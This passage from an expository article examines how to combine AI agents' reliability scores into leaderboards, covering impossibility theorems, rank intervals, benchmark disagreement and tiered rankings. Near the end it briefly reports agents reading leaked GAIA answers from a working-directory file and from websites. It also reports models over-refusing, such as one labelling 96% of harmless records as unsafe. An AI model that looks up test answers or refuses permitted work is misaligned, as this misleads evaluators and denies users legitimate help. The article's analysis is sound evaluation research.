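2. Two agents with the same scores on every measure tie.
3. The order of two agents depends only on their own scores.
4. An agent that is ahead on every measure ranks higher.
5. If X ranks above Y, small enough changes in their scores don't alter that (continuity).
6. The order stays the same when the evaluator rescales each group in any way that its scale type permits (invariance).
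7. No group settles the whole ranking alone, with the measures outside it not even breaking ties.

If the measures in the group that decides the ranking can't be compared with one another, a single measure determines the result. This is worse than a lexicographic rule, which at least uses the other measures to break ties.

An example with two measures from different groups shows why. Let Y score 0 on both, and let X score 1 on the first and −1 on the second. X and Y can't tie. If they did, rescaling would make an agent with 2 and −.5 tie with Y as well, but that agent beats X on both measures and so should rank above Y. Now suppose X ranks above Y. Since the evaluator may rescale each measure separately, an agent with .001 and −1,000 must also rank above Y. No loss on the second measure, however large, can then outweigh a gain on the first, however small. By continuity, even an agent with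 no gain on the first measure can't rank below Y because of a loss on the second, so the second measure doesn't count at all. If X ranks below Y instead, the same argument shows that the first measure doesn't count.

The theorem doesn't cover absolute scales, on which no rescaling makes sense. Hedden and Nebel set these aside and give voter turnout as a possible example. Accuracy, coverage and attack success rate are percentages of the same kind, so the theorem doesn't apply to a profile made up only of these. But that doesn't settle how many points of coverage would make up for a one-point rise in attack success.

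### The escape routes

Hedden and Nebel consider seven ways to avoid Khmelnitskaya's conclusion and find most unconvincing as general solutions. Several seem to work better for a leaderboard than for the philosophical concepts Hedden and Nebel have in mind, such as democracy or welfare.

The rule could pick a winner without ranking the other systems. That would suit a buyer who needs one agent, but not a public leaderboard, and Hedden and Nebel suspect that a similar theorem applies to picking a winner. One could also deny that more of a measured quantity is always better. For example, a system that abstains on every question is useless, so a high abstention rate isn't good in itself. Hedden and Nebel would keep condition 4 and redefine the measure as closeness to the ideal amount.

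Another route is to compare measures across groups. Hedden and Nebel resist this because it seems senseless to ask whether a person has more knowledge than pleasure. But a company can often make such comparisons. If it knows what a wrong answer costs to fix and what a break-in would cost, it can express both in dollars, using its own accounts and no general theory of reliability. A leaderboard that serves thousands of companies has no such accounts to use.

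Giving up continuity permits strict priorities, and some of the resulting rules are less crude than a lexicographic order. Hedden and Nebel describe one for two groups. It compares agents by their lowest score in the first group, then by their total in the second group, then by their second-lowest score in the first group, and so on. Neither group has priority throughout, but the slightest drop in the lowest score in the first group outweighs any gain elsewhere.

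Even without continuity, the remaining conditions have strange consequences if an agent that leads on one measure and ties on the others must rank higher. Suppose each measure is a group of its own, and agents X and Z are compared with an agent that scores zero on every measure. If X and Z both beat this agent on the same measures and trail it on the same others, they must both rank above it or both rank below it, regardless of the sizes of the gaps.

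Hedden and Nebel's own solution is to reject invariance. Invariance rightly requires a ranking to stay the same when someone switches from pounds to kilograms, but it also requires the ranking to stay the same when the agents themselves change in a way that has the same effect on the numbers.

Suppose it costs an attacker $100 to break agent X and $300 to break agent Y, and X is slightly better calibrated. A company that stands to lose $200 may choose Y, because attacking X would be profitable and attacking Y would not. If both attacks became a hundred times as expensive, neither would be profitable, and the company could sensibly switch to X for its calibration. Quoting the original prices in cents also multiplies the numbers by a hundred, but gives the company no reason to switch. Invariance treats the two changes alike because, without units, they produce the same numbers.

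Hedden and Nebel therefore let rules work with quantities that include their units, such as 5 kilograms. An evaluator could give an agent one point for every $1,000 of attack cost and subtract one point for every 0.01 of calibration error. The ranking is the same whether attack cost is measured in dollars or cents, because $1,000 is 100,000 cents. Such a rule is continuous, respects independence and has no dictator.

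The reply shows convincingly that invariance needs a better defence than the harmlessness of changing units. Hedden and Nebel mention some possible defences, such as the simplicity of the rules that satisfy it. But dropping invariance leaves an enormous number of rules. The scales don't determine whether $1,000 or $10,000 should match .01 of calibration error. Hedden and Nebel welcome this variety because different concepts may need different rules, and they don't recommend a particular one. An evaluator who drops invariance therefore has to choose the units, which amounts to choosing exchange rates between dimensions.

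### When the measures fit together

Arrow's and Khmelnitskaya's theorems both require a rule to work for every possible pattern of scores, but real measures don't produce every pattern. For example, large models tend to be both more accurate and slower. If a rule fails only on patterns that never occur, the failure does no harm.

Hedden and Nebel doubt that this is a general way around Khmelnitskaya's theorem, because an evaluator has to choose a rule before knowing the results, so the rule should work for any results that might turn up. They add that a version of the theorem holds even for one fixed list of known scores, provided that every possible combination of scores belongs to some agent on the list. A leaderboard of 15 agents is far from meeting that condition.

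For pairwise majority, the prospects are better. Mathematicians have found several patterns that guarantee a consistent majority order, which then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. Gordienko and colleagues tested benchmarks for three of them:

- **Single-peaked:** the evaluator can arrange the models along one line so that each measure has a best point on it, and models do worse the further they are from that point in either direction.
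- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models splits into two parts such that each measure places one part entirely above or entirely below the other.
- **Near-consensus:** any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The guarantee for the first two patterns also requires an odd number of measures. Evaluators can still weight the measures differently by counting some more than once, because both patterns still hold when a measure is repeated.

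One of the study's examples is single-peaked even though each measure has a different winner. On questions about human ageing, a newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate (85.7%), GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. If the older GPT-4 is placed between the other two models, every measure has a single peak. Ranking the models by majority across the measures puts the older GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and the newer GPT-4 third.

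Among three models, a profile is single-peaked if at least one model is never last. Agents A, B and C fail this test, since C is last on consistency, B on predictability and A on robustness. The standard example of a majority cycle has the same pattern, and Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests checking as an exercise that no ordering of its options along a line makes it single-peaked. Of the 56 trios among the eight agents in the Princeton table, only two produce a cycle: A, B and C, and A, B and F.

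Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns in HELM's results for the 57 subjects of MMLU. They tested 3,486 settings, each pairing a set of models with a set of metrics. The profile was single-peaked on every subject in 1,426 settings (41%), group-separable on every subject in 1,208 (35%) and close to consensus on every subject in 461 (13%). The results depend strongly on which metrics are combined. The table gives the share of individual subject profiles with each pattern, for sets of three metrics.

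| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The perfect result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the accuracy metrics are so alike that the evaluator could have used just one of them. The last row is closer to a reliability profile because its metrics measure different things.

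Short lists of models also make the results look stronger than they are. With three models and three metrics, 92.6% of the profiles were single-peaked, but so are 77.8% of random ones. With nine models, the share fell to 22.6%, which is far above the less than .01% expected by chance but too low to rely on. The 41% figure comes from breaking ties alphabetically, and breaking them at random lowers it to about 30%.

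In the study's comparison of older machine-learning methods on accuracy and robustness, pairwise majority gave a consistent order on 51 of the 63 datasets, although only seven were single-peaked and only 17 had any of the three patterns. The patterns are sufficient for a consistent order but not necessary, so an evaluator who finds none of them should check the majority results directly before abandoning pairwise majority. Even if the order is consistent, adding one agent can create a cycle.

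### Strategic voters

Other theorems concern honest reporting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every reasonable rule for electing one winner from three or more candidates sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Eberl and Lederer, 2026) proves a counterpart for rules that combine several rankings into one.

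They assume that each voter wants the final order to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever bring the result closer to their true order by reporting a different one. The Kemeny rule fails this test in an example with five voters and four candidates:

| Voter | True order |
|---|---|
| 1 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 2 | Y, Z, W, X |
| 3 | Z, X, W, Y |
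| 4 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 5 | W, Z, Y, X |

If everyone is honest, the Kemeny order is Z, W, X, Y, which disagrees with voter 4's true order on four of the six pairs. If voter 4 pretends to rank Y above X, the Kemeny order becomes Y, Z, W, X, which disagrees with voter 4's true order on only three pairs.

Eberl and Lederer's main theorem shows that no strategyproof rule can both treat all voters alike and respect unanimous preferences. It holds for five or more candidates when the number of voters is even, and for four candidates when the number of voters is a multiple of four. But rules that meet all these requirements exist for four candidates with three or five voters, and with up to three candidates the Kemeny rule is strategyproof. Another result is that, with four candidates and at least three voters, a rule cannot be strategyproof if it returns the majority order whenever that order is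 consistent.

Eberl and Lederer used a computer to find the core of the main proof. They wrote the requirements for five candidates and two voters as a logical formula with about 228,000 variables and 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in less than a minute that the formula has no solution. A readable proof of this case takes more than 20 pages, so they also checked the whole theorem with the proof assistant Isabelle.

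Voters can gain a lot by misreporting. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and under the Kemeny rule a misreport can, in the worst case, multiply the number of pairs on which the result matches the voter's true order by at least 35. Under average rank, even a voter whose true order is the exact reverse of the result of honest reporting can sometimes gain.

This theorem is harder to apply to a leaderboard than Arrow's, because nobody benefits merely from the final order resembling the order on a measure such as calibration. It becomes relevant when somebody with a stake in the result supplies a ranking. Eberl and Lederer mention systems that combine the output of several algorithms, one of which may be malicious. An evaluator would face the same problem with a panel of testing firms if one of them also sold a model on the list. If the evaluator can rerun each firm's tests, it can catch a false report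 without a strategyproof rule.

Developers also act strategically, but in ways the theorem doesn't cover. A developer wants its own agent near the top and may not care about the order of the others. It can also change its agent's scores on several measures at once, whereas a voter in the theorem changes one whole ranking. A better guide to the risk of manipulation is the number of tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. The requirement to treat all voters alike can also be dropped when the voters are measures. Without it, some strategyproof rules respect unanimity, and some of those have no dictator.

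### Comparisons the theorems leave intact

These theorems don't imply that every ranking is meaningless. A rule breaks one of Arrow's conditions if it fails on a single possible pattern of scores, but it may still work well on the actual list. Comparisons based on dominance also still hold. C is ahead of H on consistency, predictability and robustness, so any rule that satisfies weak Pareto ranks C higher.

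Ranking rules often agree on comparisons that dominance does not settle. The plain average, average rank, pairwise majority and worst-measure scoring give different orders at the top of the Princeton table, but all four place A, B, C, D and E above both G and H. Only a rule that gives robustness very heavy weight or strict priority could place G above any of the five, and even such a rule could not place H above any of them. The order of A and B is far less secure because it depends on how much predictability counts relative to the other two measures.

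## Checking a ranking for reversals

The order of A and B could change with a different set of questions as well as with different weights. To find out which places in a ranking are secure, an evaluator can change one thing at a time, rank the systems again and record each one's place:

1. **Resample the questions.** Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and rank the systems on those. Do this a few thousand times.
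2. **Reword the prompts** and rank the systems under each wording.
3. **Change the benchmark**, or rank on each benchmark separately if the score averages several.
4. **Drop each system in turn, and add a weak one.** This matters most for average rank and min-max rescaling, under which a newcomer can reorder the others.
5. **Vary the weights, the rescaling and the kind of mean.**

Each version of the ranking should start from the raw answers. If the ranking uses min-max rescaling, for example, every resample needs its own lowest and highest scores. Resampling comes first because it shows how far systems move in the ranking by chance. If a new wording or benchmark moves a system no further than that, chance alone may explain the change.

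### Resampling the questions

Statisticians call this kind of resampling a bootstrap. All the systems should face the same resampled questions, because a hard set of questions lowers every score. Suppose two agents answer 100 questions. Both get the same 70 right, the first agent alone gets another 10, and the second alone gets another 4, so they score 80 and 74. The six-point gap has a standard error of 3.7 points, which is roughly how much the gap would vary from one set of questions to another. If the evaluator ignored that the agents answered the same questions, they would calculate a standard error of 5.9 points.

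Gordienko and colleagues drew 10,000 such resamples for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. They ranked sets of three to nine models by pairwise majority on accuracy, time per answer and output length. The original majority order was consistent in 3,825 of 4,731 cases. In those cases, the original winner still beat every other model in an average of 87.1% of the resamples, but the whole order stayed the same in only 75.6%. About 6% of the resamples in those cases produced no consistent order.

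Another test varied each model's running time within a limit while holding the other two metrics fixed. A winner passed only if it stayed first under every combination of changes within that limit.

| Limit on the change in running time | Winner always the same | Whole order always the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| 5% | 92.4% | 80.9% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 67.3% |

Running times can probably vary by 10% just because a server is busy, so about a third of these rankings could change for reasons unrelated to the models.

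### Intervals for ranks

A bootstrap also gives a range of places for each system, but the range can be too narrow when systems are equally good. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) tested this in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, using simulated leaderboards with known true scores. Without ties, the bootstrap ranges contained a system's true rank about 98% of the time on average. With ties, the figure fell to 66%. If five systems are equally good, each one's range should run from first to fifth. But a single sample puts them in some order by chance, and resamples of that sample tend to repeat that order.

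The alternative they recommend tests every pair of systems and then counts the clear results:

$$\text{best place} = 1 + \text{number of systems clearly better}$$

$$\text{worst place} = \text{number of systems} - \text{number clearly worse}$$

If two of eight agents are clearly better than F and two are clearly worse, F ranks somewhere from third to sixth. The tests correct for the number of comparisons, since some pairs would otherwise look different by chance. In the simulations, rank intervals like this one contained the true rank at least 98% of the time, with or without ties.

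A 95% interval of this kind holds for one system at a time, which is enough for a buyer considering one agent. A leaderboard operator who wants all the intervals to be right at once needs a stricter correction, which makes them wider. The operator also needs a different method to update the intervals while results are still coming in. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) points out that ordinary intervals are valid for only a single look at the data. With weekly updates, the chance that at least one version excludes a true rank is higher than 5%. The paper constructs intervals that stay valid however often people check the data.

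A buyer may also want to know how a system will rank on a task that nobody has tested yet. To predict this, Neuhof and Benjamini compute an interval for the system's rank on each known task and cut off the most extreme ends. The method assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the old ones. It needs at least three tasks, so it wouldn't work with Princeton's two benchmarks, and a useful guarantee requires many more. If the evaluator splits a 10% allowance for error equally between the method's two stages, the interval can't exclude any place at either end with fewer than 39 tasks. In their own example, with 44 machine-learning methods and 51 datasets, Neuhof and Benjamini chose settings that guarantee only 45% coverage.

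### Rewording the prompts

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared how prompt and subject affect the order of 15 models on MMLU. They used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and 100 variants of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated the prompts as the sample, but when they treated the subjects as the sample, the models' intervals overlapped and any of three models could have been fourth. The models were still clearly distinguishable with a random 57 of the prompts, so the number of prompts doesn't explain the difference. On virology alone, almost all the models were statistically equal.

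The intervals describe an average over all the prompt variants, so the order can still reverse under individual prompts. Suppose one model leads another by 1 point on average, but the lead has a standard deviation of 3 points from prompt to prompt. Over 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.3 points, so the lead is clear. With a single prompt, which is all that many leaderboards use, the weaker model would come out ahead more than a third of the time.

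Princeton's data allow a similar check on agents, because multiplying accuracy by prompt robustness gives a rough accuracy on reworded tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA allows this check on each benchmark separately. The page doesn't name the 15 agents, but their accuracies and other scores match them to rows in the tracker. The tracker averages GAIA and τ-bench scores, so an agent's τ-bench score is twice that average minus its GAIA score, with a rounding error of up to about .015.

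On GAIA, rewording lowers the scores but hardly changes the order. A drops from 68.5% to about 53% and D from 76% to about 66%, but the rank correlation between the original and reworded orders is about .97 across the 15 agents, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The main exception is B, which loses only about three points and moves from third to first.

On the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench, the correlation is still about .9, but after rewording F moves from fifth to first and B falls from first to about fifth. Before rewording, only about five points separated them, little more than one task. Rewording therefore seems to preserve the broad order but reshuffle agents that were already close.

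### Changing the benchmark

The choice of benchmark matters much more for reliability than for accuracy. The table compares the 15 Princeton agents' rankings on GAIA and τ-bench.

| Measure | Rank correlation | One of the largest changes from GAIA to τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .95 | The thirteenth agent on the tracker falls from 8th to 11th |
| Predictability | .7 | GPT-5.2 falls from joint 4th to 10th |
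| Overall reliability | .65 | The tenth agent falls from 5th to 13th |
| Robustness | .3 | Claude 3 Haiku rises from 14th to near the top |
| Consistency | .1 | F (GPT-5.5) rises from 14th to about 2nd |

Among the narrower metrics, the correlation between GAIA and the airline tasks is about 0 for prompt robustness and about .7 for calibration. In these data, then, an agent's sensitivity to wording on GAIA does not predict its sensitivity to wording on the airline tasks.

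The largest reversal in overall reliability is between the tenth agent and F. On GAIA, the tenth agent scores .82 and F scores .79, even though the tenth agent completes only 26% of the tasks and F completes 63%. Much of the tenth agent's score comes from failing the same tasks every time, which gives it an outcome consistency of .82. On τ-bench, F is ahead, with a score of .89 against about .70.

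GPT-5.2, eleventh on the tracker, scores higher for consistency but lower for predictability on τ-bench than on GAIA. Its consistency score on GAIA is .59, the lowest of the 15 agents. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists its consistency as .80, about fifth place, and its predictability as .69, compared with .78 on GAIA.

Noise accounts for some of these changes. Accuracy on τ-bench ranges from about 20% to 85%, so small errors rarely change the order. Consistency ranges only from about .72 to .87. If an agent's five runs all agree on 70% of the tasks and split on the rest, its outcome consistency over 26 tasks has a standard error of about .07, nearly half that range. Even an exact repeat of the airline test under the same conditions would probably reorder many agents on consistency.

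F's change is harder to attribute to chance. Its consistency rises from .61 to .84, while A's stays about the same (.81 and about .83). Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks such as those in τ-bench make consistent behaviour easier. That could explain why F improves, but it doesn't explain why A stays about the same.

### Different tests of the same systems

Tests of different reliability properties can also rank agents differently. In Princeton's tracker, the rank correlation between calibration and prompt robustness is only about 0.2. Agent A ranks first on calibration and tenth on prompt robustness, while the tenth agent ranks thirteenth on calibration and third on prompt robustness. This is no reason to distrust either test, since they measure different properties.

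How much such tests agree depends partly on how they define the property. Stanford's first HELM results, in 2022, showed a strong correlation between accuracy and robustness to changes such as typos. HELM measured robustness as accuracy on the worst variant of each question, so more accurate models had an advantage. Princeton's ratio removes that advantage. In HELM, the relation between accuracy and calibration varied by question set, with more accurate models worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA.

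Disagreement between tests of the same property is more worrying. Desai and colleagues (2026) studied 56 capability and safety benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agree only weakly. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) cites this finding and examines the problem in detail for persuasion. Persuasion isn't a reliability property, but the paper's method would work for one.

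Researchers ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models, with the same simulated listener and judge wherever a test needed them. The tasks ranged from writing a more persuasive version of a text to talking the listener into donating money to a con artist. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 was first on two tests and last on another.

To find out whether noise caused the disagreement, Dementaviciute and colleagues first measured how well each test agreed with itself. They split its items at random into halves, compared the scores from the two halves and adjusted the result to the full length of the test. Eight of the nine tests had a reliability between .82 and .99. Reliability limits how well two tests can agree. If two tests measure exactly the same thing with reliabilities of .82 and .90, noise keeps their expected correlation down to about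 √(.82 × .90), or .86. Dividing an observed correlation *ρ* by this limit estimates what it would be without noise:

$$\text{corrected correlation} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}}$$

where *r_a* and *r_b* are the two reliabilities. The average rank correlation between the eight tests was .25, and the correction raised it only to .29. So the tests agreed far less than their own reliability would have allowed, and noise explains little of the gap. The average itself is uncertain, with an interval from 0 to .50, because there were only 15 models.

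Refusals explain more of the low correlation. The researchers scored refused tasks as zero, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick the listener into saying a codeword. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation to .34. Some refusals were indirect. When asked to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. In the paragraphs where it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. The test had ranked the models largely by their willingness to do the task. Plain accuracy also depends partly on how willing a model is to answer.

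The type of task may matter too. The five tests of honest persuasion correlated with one another at .56 on average, while the three tests of manipulation correlated at .03. But the researchers compared 18 ways of grouping the eight tests, and no grouping remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Most of the agreement came from the weaker models. The average correlation was .35 among the ten smaller models and zero among the five strongest. Princeton's predictability scores follow the same pattern. The rankings on GAIA and τ-bench correlate at about .7 across all 15 agents, but negatively among A to F alone. Six agents are too few to take the negative sign seriously. Still, a high correlation over a long list doesn't show that two tests rank the leaders similarly, and the leaders are usually the systems a buyer is choosing between.

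### Telling noise from a real trade-off

A reversal between two systems is well established only if each is clearly ahead on a different test. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of a pair "statistically resolved" when the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. If the interval includes zero on either test, the reversal may be noise.

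On GAIA, agent A scores .84 on predictability and agent B scores .73. The standard error of that gap is at most about .045 if the two agents' errors are unrelated, and smaller if they tend to misjudge the same tasks. On reworded tasks, B's accuracy is about 70% and A's is about 53%, and the standard error of that gap is about five points. Both gaps are more than twice their standard errors, so this looks like a real trade-off, in which A judges its own work better and B handles rewording better.

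On τ-bench, both advantages appear to reverse. B leads on predictability by about .03, and A leads on reworded tasks by about two points. But with 26 tasks, the standard errors could be as large as .10 and 12 points, so neither lead is meaningful. More tasks would settle the matter, but halving a standard error takes four times as many, so resolving a gap of .03 in predictability could take about 1,100 airline tasks.

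With enough tasks, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an indifference margin, such as two points of accuracy, and testing whether the gap is larger than that, so that a trade-off counts only if it is large enough to matter. The evaluator should choose the margin from knowledge of the application or from a separate part of the data.

Faulty tests can also cause reversals, and resampling can't detect them because every resample contains the same faults. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 airline tasks with errors, predictability and safety improved for almost all agents, but consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. If an agent solves a task but the answer key is wrong, its justified confidence looks like overconfidence. An evaluator could easily mistake this apparent overconfidence for a trade-off between calibration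 and consistency.

The Princeton group also found that agents could access the answers to GAIA's questions. A file in the agent's working directory contained the correct answer, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The group has since fixed these leaks. Looking up answers raises accuracy and probably consistency, so leaks like these could raise an agent's GAIA scores without changing its τ-bench scores. When two benchmarks disagree sharply about an agent, an evaluator should read some of its transcripts before concluding that its strengths depend on the task.

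### Reporting the range of places

The table summarises eight versions of the Princeton ranking for agents A to H: the published average, GAIA alone, τ-bench alone, three versions that each double the weight of one measure, min-max rescaling over all 15 agents, and average rank over all 15 agents. A shared first place counts as half. On τ-bench, rounding hides the order within three groups (A and B; C, D and E; G and H), so each of these agents gets every place it could hold.

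| Agent | Published place | Range of places | Times first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1–3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1–3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1–6 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4–6 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 4–6 | 0 |
| F | 6 | 2–7 | 0 |
| G | 7 | 6–8 | 0 |
| H | 8 | 7–8 | 0 |

F has one of the two widest ranges of ranks, mostly because of the choice of benchmark. F ranks second on τ-bench and seventh on GAIA. C ranks first only when the ranking uses average rank. G and H never rank above sixth, so a buyer could drop them under any of these versions.

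The last column depends on which versions the evaluator included, so it isn't the probability that A is the best agent. With more versions that weight consistency heavily, B would have come first more often, so it is best to fix the list of versions before seeing the results. A fuller analysis would also resample the questions within each version, which would widen the ranges. Reporting the effect of resampling separately helps because more questions can narrow that part of the range, but only a decision about weights or benchmarks can narrow the rest.

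The top-ranked system's score is probably too high. Suppose eight agents each have a true accuracy of 80% and each answers a separate set of 191 questions. The best would be expected to score about 84%, purely by luck. The remedy is to retest the winner on fresh questions.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, build a check into the choice of configuration. They compared 24 configurations of language models by their poor responses instead of their averages. They used 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each configuration, a score that at least 90% of its responses should reach. They then tested the floors on 2,500 new prompts and chose the configuration with the highest floor that passed. Over 500 trials, the winner's floor was correct 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%, and the method made no choice in 2.4% of trials. The guarantee covers only the scores that a panel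 of language models gave the responses, so its value depends on how well those models recognise harmful answers.

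## Choosing between a single ranking, tiers, a shortlist and the full profile

Once an evaluator has tested a ranking for reversals and knows which places are secure, they can decide how much of the order to publish. A full order from first to last is only one option:

| Format | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | A place for every system | The sizes of the gaps, and which comparisons depend on the rule |
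| Tiers | Clear differences between groups | The order within each tier |
| Partial order | Comparisons that hold under a stated range of judgements | An answer for the remaining pairs |
| Shortlist | The strongest candidates | The order among them, and everything about the rest |
| Rankings by use | Differences between kinds of work | An overall leader |
| Full profile | Every score | Any judgement of how the scores add up |

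An evaluator can publish several of these formats together. Princeton's tracker shows a ranking next to the full profile, and Artificial Analysis reports some abilities, such as performance in languages other than English, separately from its Intelligence Index.

### The case for a single ranking

A buyer eventually has to pick one system, so somebody must decide how far robustness makes up for inconsistency. If the evaluator publishes only a profile, readers make that decision privately, often without noticing, and nobody can check their unwritten weights. Readers can check and correct a published rule. For example, four readers found the mistake in Princeton's formula for outcome consistency because the group had published it.

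Artificial Analysis accepts that its index "may not apply directly to every use case" but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. It also publishes the weight of each of the nine tests, so readers who disagree with the weights can change them.

This is a good argument against publishing a profile with no guidance, but a weaker one for giving everyone the same order, since buyers can also write down their own weights and ask a colleague to check them. A single published order serves all its readers only if they would accept similar weights, or if different weights would give nearly the same order, as they would if the scores mostly reflected one underlying property.

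### Whether the scores reflect one underlying factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain this. Researchers look for such a factor in AI systems by finding the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between systems. If that average captures nearly all the variation, a single ranking loses little information.

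For capability, one average usually captures most of the variation in models' scores. Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few such averages were enough to predict models' performance on other tasks, including agent work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied, and found that one average captured 79% of the variation. The figure was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% for 19 models on five tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). But the figure depends on the tests. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks and found two dimensions, the larger of which captured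 only 39%.

A single number loses some information even about capability. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agent work from their scores on the other eleven. Three factors predicted slightly better than one, lowering the mean squared error by .037 on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better than three, but those methods were less accurate. The main factor rises with release date, which accounts for about half of its variation. It looks so dominant partly because newer models are better at almost everything, a trend that is little help in comparing two models released in the same month.

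These studies mostly cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and professional work. Reliability measures follow capability much less closely:

- Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with their resistance to attack. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into defences.
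- Bell (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions that they should decline to answer. Larger models were little better at this, and training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average. Jackson and colleagues similarly found that larger models knew more facts but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.
- Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more from run to run.

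Reliability measures also agree poorly with one another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three safety benchmarks for agents. The median correlation between benchmarks was .22, and a standard test found no common factor, though 18 models are too few to rule one out. With only seven models, the researchers had seen a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks, but it disappeared when they added the other 11. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score for not completing harmful tasks but wrongly labelled 96% of harmless records as unsafe. The first score doesn't separate refusing from failing, so a weak model can look safe.

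The Princeton scores show a similar pattern. Across the 15 agents, the correlations between consistency, predictability and robustness range from about .2 to .4. The best single average captures 53% of the variation in these three scores, but with so few agents, unrelated scores would often give nearly half by chance. Accuracy correlates .93 with predictability, .54 with consistency and .31 with robustness. A buyer could therefore infer a good deal about predictability from a capability ranking, partly because predictability depends on accuracy by definition, but much less about the other two. The evidence for one factor supports a single ranking by capability better than one by reliability.

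### Partial orders and tiers

A partial order ranks two systems only when the evidence supports it. If dominance is the only criterion, F and G cannot be ranked against any other agent in the Princeton table.

An evaluator can rank more pairs of agents by setting a range of acceptable weights and placing one agent above another only if it scores at least as high under every set of weights in that range. Suppose there are three measures and each must get at least .2 of the weight. The most uneven sets then give .6 to one measure and .2 to each of the others. An agent that scores at least as high as another under these three sets also does so under every other set in the range, because each of those is a weighted average of the three.

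| Agent | Consistency has .6 | Predictability has .6 | Robustness has .6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .848 | .856 | .896 |
| B | .854 | .838 | .898 |
| C | .818 | .834 | .898 |
| D | .816 | .824 | .880 |
| E | .810 | .818 | .882 |
| F | .788 | .828 | .884 |
| G | .760 | .764 | .876 |
| H | .770 | .774 | .846 |

This ranks 22 of the 28 pairs, while dominance ranks nine. The agents fall into three tiers: A, B and C, then D, E and F, then G and H. Every agent ranks above all those in lower tiers for any weights in the range. Within the tiers, the only ranking is B above C. The two tie when robustness has .6 of the weight, so a slightly higher robustness score for C would leave them unranked.

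Some of the leads are very small. If C's consistency were .765 instead of .77, C would no longer rank above D, and the boundary between the top two tiers would be less clear. If a list does not divide into tiers, the evaluator can publish the partial order as a diagram. The evaluator can also form tiers from rank intervals, which reflect measurement error instead of disagreement about weights.

Each test produces its own partial order, and Rodemann and Blocher summarise these orders with a kind of median. They treat an order as lying between several others if it includes every comparison that those others share and only comparisons that at least one of them makes. For example, if one test shows only that X beats Y and another shows only that X beats Z, an order containing both results lies between them. An order's depth is roughly the share of groups of observed orders that it lies between.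 In their comparison of methods for training neural networks, depth ranged from .29 for the least typical order to .65 for the most typical. A leaderboard operator could publish the most and least typical orders, so that readers see the usual result and the strongest exception.

A related method, by Christoph Jansen and colleagues, also uses the sizes of gaps on measures where they are meaningful. It ranks one classifier above another only if the first has at least as high an average value across datasets under every way of valuing the scores that fits the known orders and gaps. Both methods may fail to rank a buyer's two favourite systems against each other, so they suit public comparisons better than purchasing decisions.

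### Finding a shortlist by majority

Gordienko and colleagues recommend a procedure for evaluators who can't give even a range of weights. It applies when none of the patterns that guarantee a consistent majority order is present:

1. Compare every pair of systems by majority across the measures. If the results form a consistent order, publish it.
2. If they don't, check whether one system still beats every other.
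3. If none does, take the smallest group in which every member beats every system outside it. Publish this shortlist along with the conflicting results inside it.

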